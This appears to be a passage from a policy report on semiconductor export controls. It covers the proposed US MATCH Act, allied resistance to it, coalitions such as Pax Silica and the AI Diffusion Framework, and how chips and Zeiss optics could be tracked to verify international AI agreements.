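American law therefore already bypasses the governments of Israel, Malaysia and Singapore for this equipment. Washington chose in 2024 to rely on the governments of Germany, the UK and Austria rather than bypass them.

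### The MATCH Act

A bill before the US Congress would end that reliance if allied governments did not tighten their own controls. Members introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both chambers on 2 April 2026. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, its numbers are H.R. 8170 and S. 4281, and its lead sponsor is Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state.

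Under the bill, American agencies would first list the chipmaking equipment that China cannot make in volume at a comparable quality. They would then ask allies to stop selling that equipment to China, and to stop selling a wider range of goods to China's advanced chip plants or servicing those goods there. By a deadline, the agencies would have to certify that every ally had done so or name those that had not. The United States would impose its own controls on exports from the named countries, and could lift them once a country adopted the restrictions.

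The original text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). In April, Baumgartner softened it in the House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). In June, he proposed adding much the same text to the annual defence bill through the House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | Original text | April and June texts |
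|---|---|---|
| Time for agencies to list the equipment | 60 days | 90 days |
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time waiver | Up to 90 more days | Up to 60 more days |
| Licence applications to sell | Refused | Normally refused |
| Servicing at advanced Chinese plants | Refused | Needs a licence |
| Law expires after | 5 years | 5 years |

To grant the waiver, officials would have to certify that the delay served American national security and that an ally was taking concrete steps to align.

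The original text covers all immersion DUV machines, regardless of precision, and several kinds of etching and deposition tools. Every version also covers parts, and the April and June texts require the agencies to consider "optics, and lasers", among other components. Germany could therefore count as an "allied supplier country", meaning any friendly state that makes the listed equipment or its parts. Servicing includes repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. The countrywide ban would exempt foreign companies' existing plants in China, such as Samsung's.

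The later texts also mention two ways to extend American control. One is to remove allies' existing exemptions, which would include Germany's place on the 2024 list. The other is to restrict how foreign companies use American components, such as the light sources that ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in California.

Companies that disobeyed would face the ordinary penalties of American export control law. These include civil fines of up to twice the value of the sale, criminal fines of up to $1 million, prison terms of up to 20 years, and a ban on receiving American goods and technology. Under the April and June texts, an American official would write directly to the heads of the foreign suppliers to warn them of these penalties.

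The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the MATCH Act in the spring. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Banks, said the Senate was expected to add it to the defence bill, but in August Semafor reported that the White House was opposed. According to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December, the Act is now tied to the defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of the year. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers it too broad and says it may slip to 2027. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington that week to argue against it. If the June text became law on 31 December, allies would have until late August 2027 to align, or late October with the waiver.

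### The argument for bypassing governments

The case for leaving second-tier governments out of a coalition that denies equipment to China has four premises:

1. The product depends on American technology.
2. Washington will enforce its rules.
3. The company will obey instead of removing the American content.
4. The company's home government will not stop it from obeying.

The coalition can block a sale without the home government's agreement if and only if all four conditions are true.

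### Does the product depend on American technology?

Almost any machine contains chips that could give the United States a claim to control it, but simple parts may not. The optical column of an EUV machine has tens of thousands of parts and surely includes some chips, but a bare replacement mirror has none. The United States could claim control over the mirror only if it was made using American technology or a major machine based on that technology. That might be hard to prove, because Zeiss built some of its own measuring equipment.

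The gap does little to help China obtain complete EUV machines, since a buyer with German mirrors would still lack ASML's light source. It could matter more if China developed its own light source and needed only the optics.

The December 2024 rule covers physical goods, so it does not reach Arm's processor designs. Other American controls apply to some of them, but Arm has argued that certain designs are of purely British origin. The premise that the United States can control foreign suppliers without their governments is therefore weakest for the UK. It hardly matters for the chip designers in Israel who work for Nvidia or Amazon, because the United States can give orders to their employers directly.

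### Would Washington enforce the rules?

In 2023 the United States fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling drives to Huawei in breach of an earlier foreign direct product rule. But Seagate is an American company and had little choice but to pay. It would be harder to enforce a rule against a German company with few American assets, and investigators would need German help to search its offices.

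Recent American policy also gives reason for doubt. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, points out that the United States has made no substantive update to its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024. The Trump administration has considered loosening them. The MATCH Act would force it to issue new rules, but Congress cannot investigate violations or decide which companies to prosecute. According to the article, the administration will probably do no more than the minimum.

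The article also suggests that the bill would make the controls close to permanent, but all three House texts expire after five years, so a supplier could decide to wait until then.

The United States would find it hard to punish a supplier that is hard to replace. Its heaviest penalty is to cut a company off from American technology. If it did that to Zeiss, ASML could not finish new EUV machines, and the companies that make chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon could not expand as planned. Washington would probably have to settle for fining Zeiss, though it could safely cut off a company that makes ordinary inspection tools and has American rivals.

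### Would the company obey?

The best evidence comes from TSMC. In May 2020 the United States extended a foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders at once and ended shipments that September, although Taiwanese law did not require it to. TSMC could not run its fabs without American tools, so it had far more to lose from disobeying than from dropping Huawei.

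ASML is in a similar position. It gets about one-fifth of its revenue from Chinese customers, according to IO+, but every EUV machine it sells needs a light source from its American subsidiary. Companies with a larger share of their sales in China and fewer American parts have more reason to replace their American suppliers, and some German firms have already been doing so.

Replacing American parts to avoid US export controls worked better under the old threshold of 25 percent American content than it would under the MATCH Act. A company can buy its motors and sensors from Europe, but under the Act it would also need chips made without American tools. Moving a factory may not help either, because equipment made in Taiwan can need an American licence when the same equipment made in Germany does not.

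Even if foreign suppliers comply, Chinese fabs might keep running. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, hire most of their service engineers for China locally. If the companies left, those engineers could keep maintaining the machines for someone else. Unauthorised dealers already sell spare parts, and a Beijing company, RSLaser, might replace some of the lasers. Some experts still think the foreign tools could stop working within a year. ChinaTalk describes lithography as the most vulnerable area, because China has no good substitute for ASML's machines.

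Restricted companies can also obtain chips through other buyers. In 2024, analysts found a TSMC-made chip inside one of Huawei's AI accelerators, apparently because another Chinese firm had ordered it. Taiwan's government might have been better placed than Washington to notice the unusual order.

### Would the home government resist?

European governments did resist in 1982. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration tried to stop the Soviet Union from building a gas pipeline to Western Europe, first by barring American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 it extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American technology under licence. Several of those European companies were building turbines with General Electric technology, so the extended ban was an early form of foreign direct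 product rule.

France and Britain ordered companies on their territory to honour their contracts. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver the equipment it had promised, despite the American ban. The United States barred some of the European companies from buying certain American goods, but Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

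The European Union had less success in 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran. An EU regulation forbade European companies to comply, but most large ones left Iran anyway because they feared losing the American market and access to dollars. In 1982, by contrast, the companies were willing to deliver and their governments gave them legal cover. ASML depends on American technology and customers, so its position is closer to that of the companies in 2018.

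Opposition to the MATCH Act grew quickly in late 2026:

- On 18 November, Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported that the Dutch government had rejected the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales as unacceptable between partners.
- On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that even if Congress passed the law, "we will seek to prevent it from taking effect", according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026).
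- On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers, as Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported.
- On 2 December, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, stood beside President Macron in Paris and called the plan "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026)).

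Xinhua, China's state news agency, has an interest in quarrels between the United States and its allies, but its report on the ministers' meeting relayed reporting by POLITICO, an American-founded outlet. On 30 November, Nieuws.nl had already carried a Dutch agency report, *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026), in which Sjoerdsma described support from large EU countries.

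Germany's support for the Dutch is the most relevant to second-tier states. Zeiss warned that the American measures would disproportionately burden European high-tech companies. Sweden, France and Belgium have smaller roles in chipmaking, and Portugal has hardly any role, so its support probably had more to do with the principle than with exports.

So far these governments have only lobbied and protested. None has promised to order a company to keep selling to China, as France and Britain ordered companies to keep supplying the pipeline. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that Brussels is already preparing for a trade confrontation. A 2023 EU law against economic coercion would let it respond with tariffs or limits on American companies' access to public contracts.

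Much of the opposition is to the method rather than to export controls themselves. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", but also offered closer coordination with Washington. Sjoerdsma objected that the bill covers equipment that cannot make AI chips. A law limited to tools for advanced chips might therefore meet less resistance.

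A government can also weaken American rules just by not helping to enforce them. Singapore does not consider itself obliged to enforce them, so American investigators cannot count on its officials for evidence. A company there that broke American rules but no Singaporean law would mainly risk losing its American suppliers and customers.

### What supporters of the MATCH Act reply

In *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argue for the bill. Among the allies affected, they name the Netherlands, Japan and, because of Zeiss's precision optics, Germany. They call the diplomatic cost of overriding allies "real but justified", arguing that relations have already survived larger shocks and that one more dispute is unlikely to end them.

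Egan and Nie also see a coordination problem. Every ally might accept tighter controls if the others adopted them too, but none wants to give up Chinese customers first. A common deadline would make them all move together. This is a good reason for a deadline, but a negotiated agreement could also set one.

Critics say that tighter controls will push China to build its own equipment. Egan and Nie answer that Chinese engineers already learn from servicing foreign machines, so the present rules also help China do this. Critics also object that suppliers would lose sales in China. Egan and Nie expect growing demand for AI chips elsewhere to make up for much of the loss. This is plausible for ASML, whose EUV output is limited by Zeiss's capacity, but less plausible for a small company that sells mainly older kinds of tool.

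ChinaTalk identifies three differences between the MATCH Act and Reagan's 1982 pipeline order. Reagan's order came suddenly, whereas the United States has negotiated over chip controls with the Netherlands and Japan for years. Both countries have also tacitly accepted some American jurisdiction over chip equipment, for example to stop smuggling through third countries. European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, while the MATCH Act threatens only the sales of particular companies.

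The first of these points applies better to the Netherlands and Japan than to Germany, which has no comparable agreement with Washington. The last is doubtful even for the Netherlands, where Sjoerdsma told parliament that such measures undermine Dutch sovereignty, particularly over national security.

Supporters also appeal to fairness, since American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced fabs while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. But CNAS concedes that the United States asks allies to give up Chinese revenue while it lets American companies sell some advanced AI chips to China. Egan and Nie want Washington to restrict its own chip sales as well. Otherwise, allied governments have an easy reason to refuse.

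The argument for bypassing governments is strongest for toolmakers in Singapore and Israel, whose products contain chips and whose governments already tolerate the December 2024 rule. It is much weaker for Germany and the UK, because American law less clearly covers a mirror without chips or a British processor design, the heaviest penalties would also hurt American chip companies, and Germany openly opposes the method. Washington could probably still prevent most German sales to China for a few years because the companies have so much to lose, but it would be relying on their fear of penalties that it might not want to impose.

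### What the rules cannot do

A foreign direct product rule can forbid a sale but cannot compel one. The United States could use such a rule to bar Zeiss from shipping mirrors to Shanghai, but not to make Zeiss supply ASML or to stop German officials from delaying a new factory. A coalition that wants a secure supply of chips therefore cannot use these rules to replace Germany's cooperation. It could threaten to withhold something Germany needs, such as AI accelerators, but that would still mean bargaining with the German government.

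A coalition without the United States would lack the rules, since they depend on American technology and law. The EU has no equivalent for chipmaking equipment. In October 2025, China announced a similar rule for foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in the magnets of many precision machines, but suspended it the following month during a trade truce. A coalition led by European or Asian governments would need each supplier's home state to apply the controls itself. Even a coalition with the United States would depend on the White House to keep enforcing the rules. It could lose most of its control over a German supplier if a new president made a deal with China.

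## Which of these states past coalitions admitted

The United States has also asked other governments to join its chip policy, and four schemes since 2022 show which ones it wanted. Three were groups of governments. The fourth, the AI Diffusion Framework, was an American regulation that sorted countries into tiers. Countries did not join it, but its favoured tier worked much like a membership list. The table covers the six second-tier states that clearly or arguably hold a chokepoint: Germany, the UK, Israel, Singapore, Malaysia and Austria.

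| Scheme | Purpose | Members or favoured countries | Second-tier states in | Second-tier states out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control arrangement, 2023 | Deny chipmaking equipment to China | United States, Netherlands, Japan | None | All six |
| Chip 4 talks, 2022–2023 | Secure supply | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | None | All six |
| AI Diffusion Framework, January–May 2025 | Limit where AI chips go | United States and 18 others | Germany, UK | Israel, Singapore, Malaysia, Austria |
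| Pax Silica, since December 2025 | Secure supply and protect technology | Seven at first, 25 by August 2026 | UK, Israel, Singapore, Germany | Malaysia; Austria takes part only through the EU |

### The 2023 arrangement on chipmaking equipment

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China without waiting for its allies. This was risky, because foreign companies could have taken the business that American companies lost. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

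In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking tools to China. None of the three governments published the terms, probably to avoid Chinese retaliation, and some officials preferred to call the agreement an "understanding". CSIS concluded from its sources and the American rules that the Dutch and Japanese had promised not to sell China substitutes for the banned American tools and to withhold their own advanced lithography machines. Together the two countries sold more than 99 percent of the world's lithography scanners and similar machines in 2019. Japan's new licence rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September.

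A larger group would have struggled to agree. Changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists need every member's consent, and Russia, a member, had said it would veto them. An EU-wide ban would have needed the agreement of all 27 member states. But EU law lets a member state add its own licence requirements, so the Dutch government could act without Germany.

CSIS nevertheless wrote that Germany and South Korea needed to join, in Germany's case because it makes key components of chipmaking machines. Germany's absence left almost no gap in export controls on lithography, because Zeiss supplies its lithography optics only to ASML, whose exports the Dutch government licenses. The main gap was in equipment that German companies sell directly to chipmakers and laboratories, such as Raith's electron-beam tools.

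According to news reports in March 2024, American officials were trying to bring Germany and South Korea into the arrangement. Germany did not formally join, but the licence requirements it added in July 2024 gave the United States part of what it wanted. It is uncertain how much the American requests mattered, since several other European governments adopted similar lists around the same time.

### The Chip 4 talks

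In 2022 the United States proposed regular talks with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan on securing chip supply. Senior officials from the four held their first video meeting in February 2023 and discussed an early warning system for shortages. South Korea was hesitant. China and Hong Kong bought more than half of its chip exports, and Samsung and SK hynix both had fabs in China. The talks produced no public agreement.

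The four members of the Chip 4 group (the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) were chosen for their fabs, which is why it was also known as "Fab 4". Even the Netherlands was left out. This membership was an odd choice for an early warning system, because when Malaysian packaging plants closed in 2021, officials in Kuala Lumpur would have known before anyone in Washington or Seoul.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

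The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework in its last week in office, in January 2025. It would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the destination. The favoured tier consisted of the United States and 18 others:

- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan.
- **Europe:** Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the UK.
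- **North America:** Canada.

Israel, Singapore, Malaysia, Austria and Switzerland were in the middle tier, along with most of the world. China and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier, where exporters could expect a refusal.

The rule set a limit on the total computing power that most buyers in each middle-tier country could import. It measured this as total processing performance (TPP), which for a single chip is

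TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Each middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and the end of 2027. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit was about 50,000 H100s. For Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, it was about 22,000 chips. By comparison, Israel's data centres are planned to hold more than 200,000 GPUs by 2030.

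Countries could receive more chips than the limit allowed. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its allowance. Small orders and orders from certain approved companies did not count towards the allowance. A large American cloud company with this approval could put up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the country's ordinary allowance.

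The rule also contained a separate exception for making chips, so the United States could have limited chip sales to data centres in Malaysia and Singapore while still relying on plants there to package and test those chips.

The best-documented objections came from Europe. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured tier. The European Commission said it was concerned about the limits on the other 17, including Austria, and argued that the EU was an opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, which has no comparable chokepoint, protested loudly. Swiss officials raised the matter with the US government. No middle-tier state is known to have threatened to withhold chips, tools or designs in response.

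In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a lower tier. The limits never applied in practice, so nobody knows whether the excluded states would eventually have retaliated.

### How Pax Silica grew

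Seven governments signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to Australia's Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). They were the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the UK. Others soon followed:

| Date | New signatories |
|---|---|
| January–February 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates, India |
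| March–May 2026 | Sweden, Finland, Philippines, Norway |
| June 2026 | Germany, Netherlands, Greece and the EU, then Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama and a few more |
| July 2026 | Italy |

*Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Other lists are slightly longer, probably because some count the EU as well as its member states.

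Of the leading six, the Netherlands attended the first summit but did not sign until June, and Taiwan has still not signed. Taiwan endorsed the same principles in a separate joint statement, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*, probably because many members do not recognise it as a state.

The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the Commission signed for the whole EU. Ambassadors from the member states had authorised this in early June. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) complains that the European Parliament held no debate beforehand and that no assessment of the effects was published. Startmag, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the member states agreed only after American reassurances, and that eastern members in particular wanted guarantees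 about supplies of AI chips. They had reason to ask, since all of them had been in the middle tier of the Diffusion Framework.

A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026, when the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK signed the San Francisco Declaration, which promises joint protection of sensitive technology and of infrastructure such as ports and power grids. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days. All three opposed the MATCH Act later that month, which may have complicated their decision on whether to sign.

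### What Pax Silica's members promise

The December 2025 declaration contains almost no firm commitments. Most of its sentences begin with phrases such as "we recognize" or "we believe". The most specific passages say that members:

- "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology;
- understand the importance of cooperating when they enforce their own rules on sensitive technology;
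- intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices, and to cooperate on screening investments.

The text sets no export controls, supply quotas or deadlines, and it has no voting procedure or penalty for members that ignore it. Singapore's government called it non-binding two days after the signing, in the MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit (2025). *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Madrid think tank Elcano Royal Institute, says the declaration introduced no new semiconductor policies and mainly sent a political message.

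Pax Silica gives its members no vote and imposes no real duties on them, so a state outside it can lose only benefits, and so far these are small. In March 2026 the US State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or how much had been spent. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) describes another benefit, faster customs processing for members' high-value goods in Panama. This would do little for Malaysian or Singaporean plants, since AI chips usually travel by air.

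The San Francisco Declaration creates five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and the security of technology. The groups could become more valuable if members use them to share warnings about shortages or agree on export controls. Bureaucracy Times notes that the declaration does not explain how governments will carry out its commitments.

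### Malaysia's position

Malaysia does not appear on any published list of Pax Silica's signatories or observers, and it did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. Singapore and the Philippines are the only Southeast Asian members. An analyst at the Asia Society said the remaining question was whether Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand would eventually sign or keep making separate minerals deals with the United States.

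Elcano attributes Malaysia's absence at the launch to its role in chip production. Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand and Mexico all assemble and test chips, but none had what the institute calls frontier capabilities in a critical stage of production. Anant Shivraj of the Boston Consulting Group gave Fortune (2025) a similar reason, saying that the first members were countries that could secure long-term control over AI technology. He thought the group might well expand.

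The coalition's expansion makes Elcano's explanation less convincing. Like Malaysia, the Philippines assembles and tests chips and has no frontier capabilities, yet it joined in April 2026. One difference is that the Philippine government asked. Its trade undersecretary, Ceferino Rodolfo, said publicly in March that the country wanted to join, according to The Manila Times' *PH wants to join tech supply chain group* (2026). The government was also willing to provide land. Malaysia may prefer to stay out, since it sells to both the United States and China and already has arrangements with Washington. No Malaysian application or American refusal is publicly known.

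Signing might not have required Malaysia to choose a side, since Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched.

### Do chokepoints explain who joined?

The founding members match the list of chokepoint states fairly well. They were the United States, Japan, South Korea and four others. Three of those four (Israel, Singapore and the UK) are second-tier states, and the fourth, Australia, is a major source of minerals.

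They do not fit the later members. On ITIF's count, 18 more signatories had joined by August 2026. The Netherlands and Germany hold chokepoints, but the other 16 or so have no hard-to-replace input to today's AI chips. They seem to have joined for a variety of reasons:

- **Minerals:** The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), a reprinted official announcement, says Norway will play a leading role in developing new supplies of critical minerals.
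- **Money and energy:** Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have large state investment funds and cheap power for data centres.
- **Diplomacy:** Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) treats India's entry as a sign that relations with Washington were recovering after a difficult year.
- **Land and location:** The Philippines is to host a 16-square-kilometre industrial zone. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* says the plan is to build on the country's minerals, its electronics industry and its closeness to Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

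Greece's membership is harder to explain. Its shipowners control the world's largest merchant fleet, which would suit a group concerned with trade routes, but Greece may have signed only because the EU and Germany were signing at the same summit.

Even the founders that fit may have been invited for other reasons. Elcano's explanation of the UK's membership cites finance, including the $23.6 billion in venture capital the UK received in 2025, and does not mention Arm. Elcano describes Singapore as a centre for finance and logistics, and Israel as a source of venture capital. All three are also close security partners of the United States. Malaysia is not, and it has one of the weakest chokepoints of the six, so either fact could explain its absence.

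The Diffusion Framework is a better test because it separates the two. Israel and Singapore were in its middle tier, while New Zealand, which has no known role in making AI chips, was in the favoured tier. Being an American ally was not enough to get into the favoured tier either, since Poland, Portugal and Greece are in NATO and were in the middle tier. The framework covered where chips might leak, and Washington had reason to worry about trading hubs such as Singapore. Eleven months later, when Washington wanted supply partners, it made Israel and Singapore founding members of Pax Silica.

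Six of the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration hold chokepoints, compared with eight of the 25 Pax Silica members overall. If the United States ever turns Pax Silica into a binding agreement, it might start from the ten signatories.

### What exclusion has cost

None of the six second-tier states is known to have withheld an input because a coalition left it out. Germany was outside the 2023 arrangement but kept supplying ASML, and Israel and Singapore kept supplying American companies while in the middle tier.

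Exclusion has rarely hurt these states. In 2023 it helped some of their companies, because they could keep selling to China after Dutch and Japanese rivals had to stop. The Diffusion Framework would have hurt Israel, Singapore and Malaysia, but the Trump administration withdrew it first. Malaysia is outside Pax Silica but has continued to attract investment, including AT&S's planned substrate lines in Kedah.

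Elcano expects the disadvantage to appear in a crisis, when members would get priority over countries that merely buy from them. The helium shortage of 2026 offers some evidence against this. Qatar had joined Pax Silica two months before the attacks stopped its production. Taiwan, which is not a signatory, switched to American helium just as Japan and South Korea did, and gas companies largely decided who got it. But Taiwan makes most of America's AI chips, so it would probably have had priority anyway. Malaysia might fare worse in a shortage of accelerators.

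China is the exception. All four schemes excluded it, and two were designed to keep technology from it. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its new rules, China announced licence requirements for exports of gallium and germanium. In December 2024, one day after a new round of American controls, it banned sales of both metals to the United States. China is far larger than any second-tier state and controls many more inputs, so it was better able to retaliate. Still, its behaviour suggests that a supplier may tolerate being left out of meetings but retaliate if it is denied something it needs.

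Membership can also provoke domestic opposition. In the Philippines, more than 70 organisations have formed a network against Pax Silica, according to Maxwell, and tens of thousands of people protested in November 2026. They fear that the industrial zone will use scarce water and electricity and displace hundreds of Indigenous people. A coalition that needed similar sites in a second-tier state could meet the same opposition.

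These cases are a weak guide to a coalition that limits AI, because none of the four schemes tried to limit its own members' AI. Pax Silica leans towards promoting AI. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate declaration under its name, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, said governments should approach AI mainly as an opportunity, not something to restrict.

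A government that joined Pax Silica could expect its chip companies to sell more. A coalition that limited AI computing, by contrast, would probably reduce sales for ASML, and therefore for Zeiss, and leave fewer chips for Penang and Singapore to package. It would also give an excluded supplier a new opportunity, because countries that wanted to escape the limits would pay well for its help. Germany's patience in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to such a coalition.

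## What monitoring AI chips would need from these states

A coalition that limits AI computing has to know where the chips are, and installed chips are hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a survey of large, visible data centres in which the research group Epoch AI located only about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Most proposals therefore also include tracking new chips from the factory.

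The coalition needs a second-tier state as a supplier if chipmaking would slow down without its product. It needs the state as an inspection site if what inspectors have to count is on its territory, because foreign officials cannot enter a plant there without the government's consent.

### From the fab to a registered data centre

The route below combines the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues with Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement. The chip IDs and the rule on who is responsible for a missing chip come from Belfield.

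1. **Fabrication:** Tracking begins when a fab makes the processor and memory dies. If inspectors cannot track a plant's output, it has to stop making AI chips.
2. **Identity:** Each chip gets a unique ID, which goes into a registry.
3. **Testing, packaging and server assembly:** Companies record every handover. If a chip disappears, the last company on record is responsible.
4. **Shipment:** Governments give the coalition's technical body 14 days' notice of any transfer. The body has to approve it, and inspectors may watch.
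5. **Installation:** Governments register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and update the list at least every 90 days.
6. **Retirement:** A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could set up fab inspections in less than a year and tracking of materials and parts, including EUV machines, in one to three years. These estimates assume political will like that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and most are given with low confidence.

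Checking that a fab has closed would require less access than tracking its output. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that satellite images and electricity monitoring could confirm a shutdown.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals. Six track chip production, but only three include fab inspections. The paper describes tracking as technically sufficient because so few companies make the chips. But it does not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, which would determine whether inspectors could enter a plant in Penang.

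### Suppliers and inspection sites

The table assigns Germany, the UK, Malaysia, Singapore and Israel to the two roles at each step.

| Step | Supplier | Inspection site |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Israel; the UK for server processors | Israel, if the coalition limits design work |
| Chipmaking machines | Germany; to a lesser extent Israel and Singapore | Germany, if inspectors count optics where Zeiss makes them |
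| Fabrication | None of the five for leading accelerators | Israel, if Intel's fab there could make AI chips |
| HBM packaging | Singapore, from 2027 | Singapore |
| Accelerator packaging and testing | Malaysia, on a small scale so far | Malaysia |
| Trade and transit | None | Singapore and Malaysia |
| Data centres | None | All five |

Germany is mainly a supplier, while Malaysia and Singapore matter more as inspection sites. Inspectors could not count the UK's chip designs as they would chips leaving a factory. They would also have to visit states with no chokepoint, such as Mexico, where contractors assemble servers.

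The draft treaty defines chipmaking equipment to include measurement, test and advanced packaging machines. If Israel and Singapore joined, Nova, Camtek and ASMPT would therefore need American and Chinese approval for each foreign sale of equipment for AI chips, as ASML would.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which would affect design centres and toolmakers more than counting would. Their list covers the design of better AI chips, advances in manufacturing them, and training methods that would let developers work outside monitored facilities. It would include Amazon's work on Trainium in Israel, and probably Trumpf's more powerful laser and Zeiss's next mirrors. It probably would not include Arm's general-purpose processors, since the draft defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI.

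To check compliance, the United States and China could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Germany would have good reason to object to Chinese auditors at Zeiss. Optics are the largest gap in China's own EUV programme, and an auditor who knew enough to judge whether a mirror project was allowed might also learn how to make the mirror.

### Counting optics at Oberkochen and Wetzlar

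Counting finished optics would be much less intrusive. Because every EUV machine needs one set from Zeiss, deliveries from its two sites limit how many machines ASML can build:

new machines = sets delivered + sets in stock at the start − sets in stock at the end − sets used for spares

ASML plans to build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, according to its *Press Release Financial Results Q2 2026* (2026). If stocks stay level, it needs one set of Zeiss optics for each machine, plus any sets it keeps as spares. If Zeiss delivers 65 sets and ASML keeps three for repairs, ASML can finish only 62 machines.

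A change in stocks can make an honest count look wrong. When ASML takes 22 weeks to build a machine and the optics arrive at the start, about 28 sets of optics are inside unfinished machines at any time (65 machines a year × 22/52). Once ASML cuts the build time to 15 weeks, that number falls to about 19, so during the change ASML could finish nine more machines than it receives sets of optics.

**Spare parts** are another difficulty, because fabs replace some mirrors, especially collectors, more often than others. Inspectors would have to count complete sets separately from single mirrors. They could also require a fab to return each old mirror when it receives a new one, to keep anyone from assembling an undeclared set from spares.

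**Machines already installed** are a bigger gap. ASML shipped 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. With 65 more in 2026, the three-year total is 157, not counting earlier shipments. A count that began in January 2026 would therefore cover at most 41 percent of the EUV machines in existence at the end of that year. Machines are also resold without new optics. ASML sold 27 used lithography systems of all types in 2025. The coalition would need a list of every installed EUV machine, including those at Intel's fab in Ireland.

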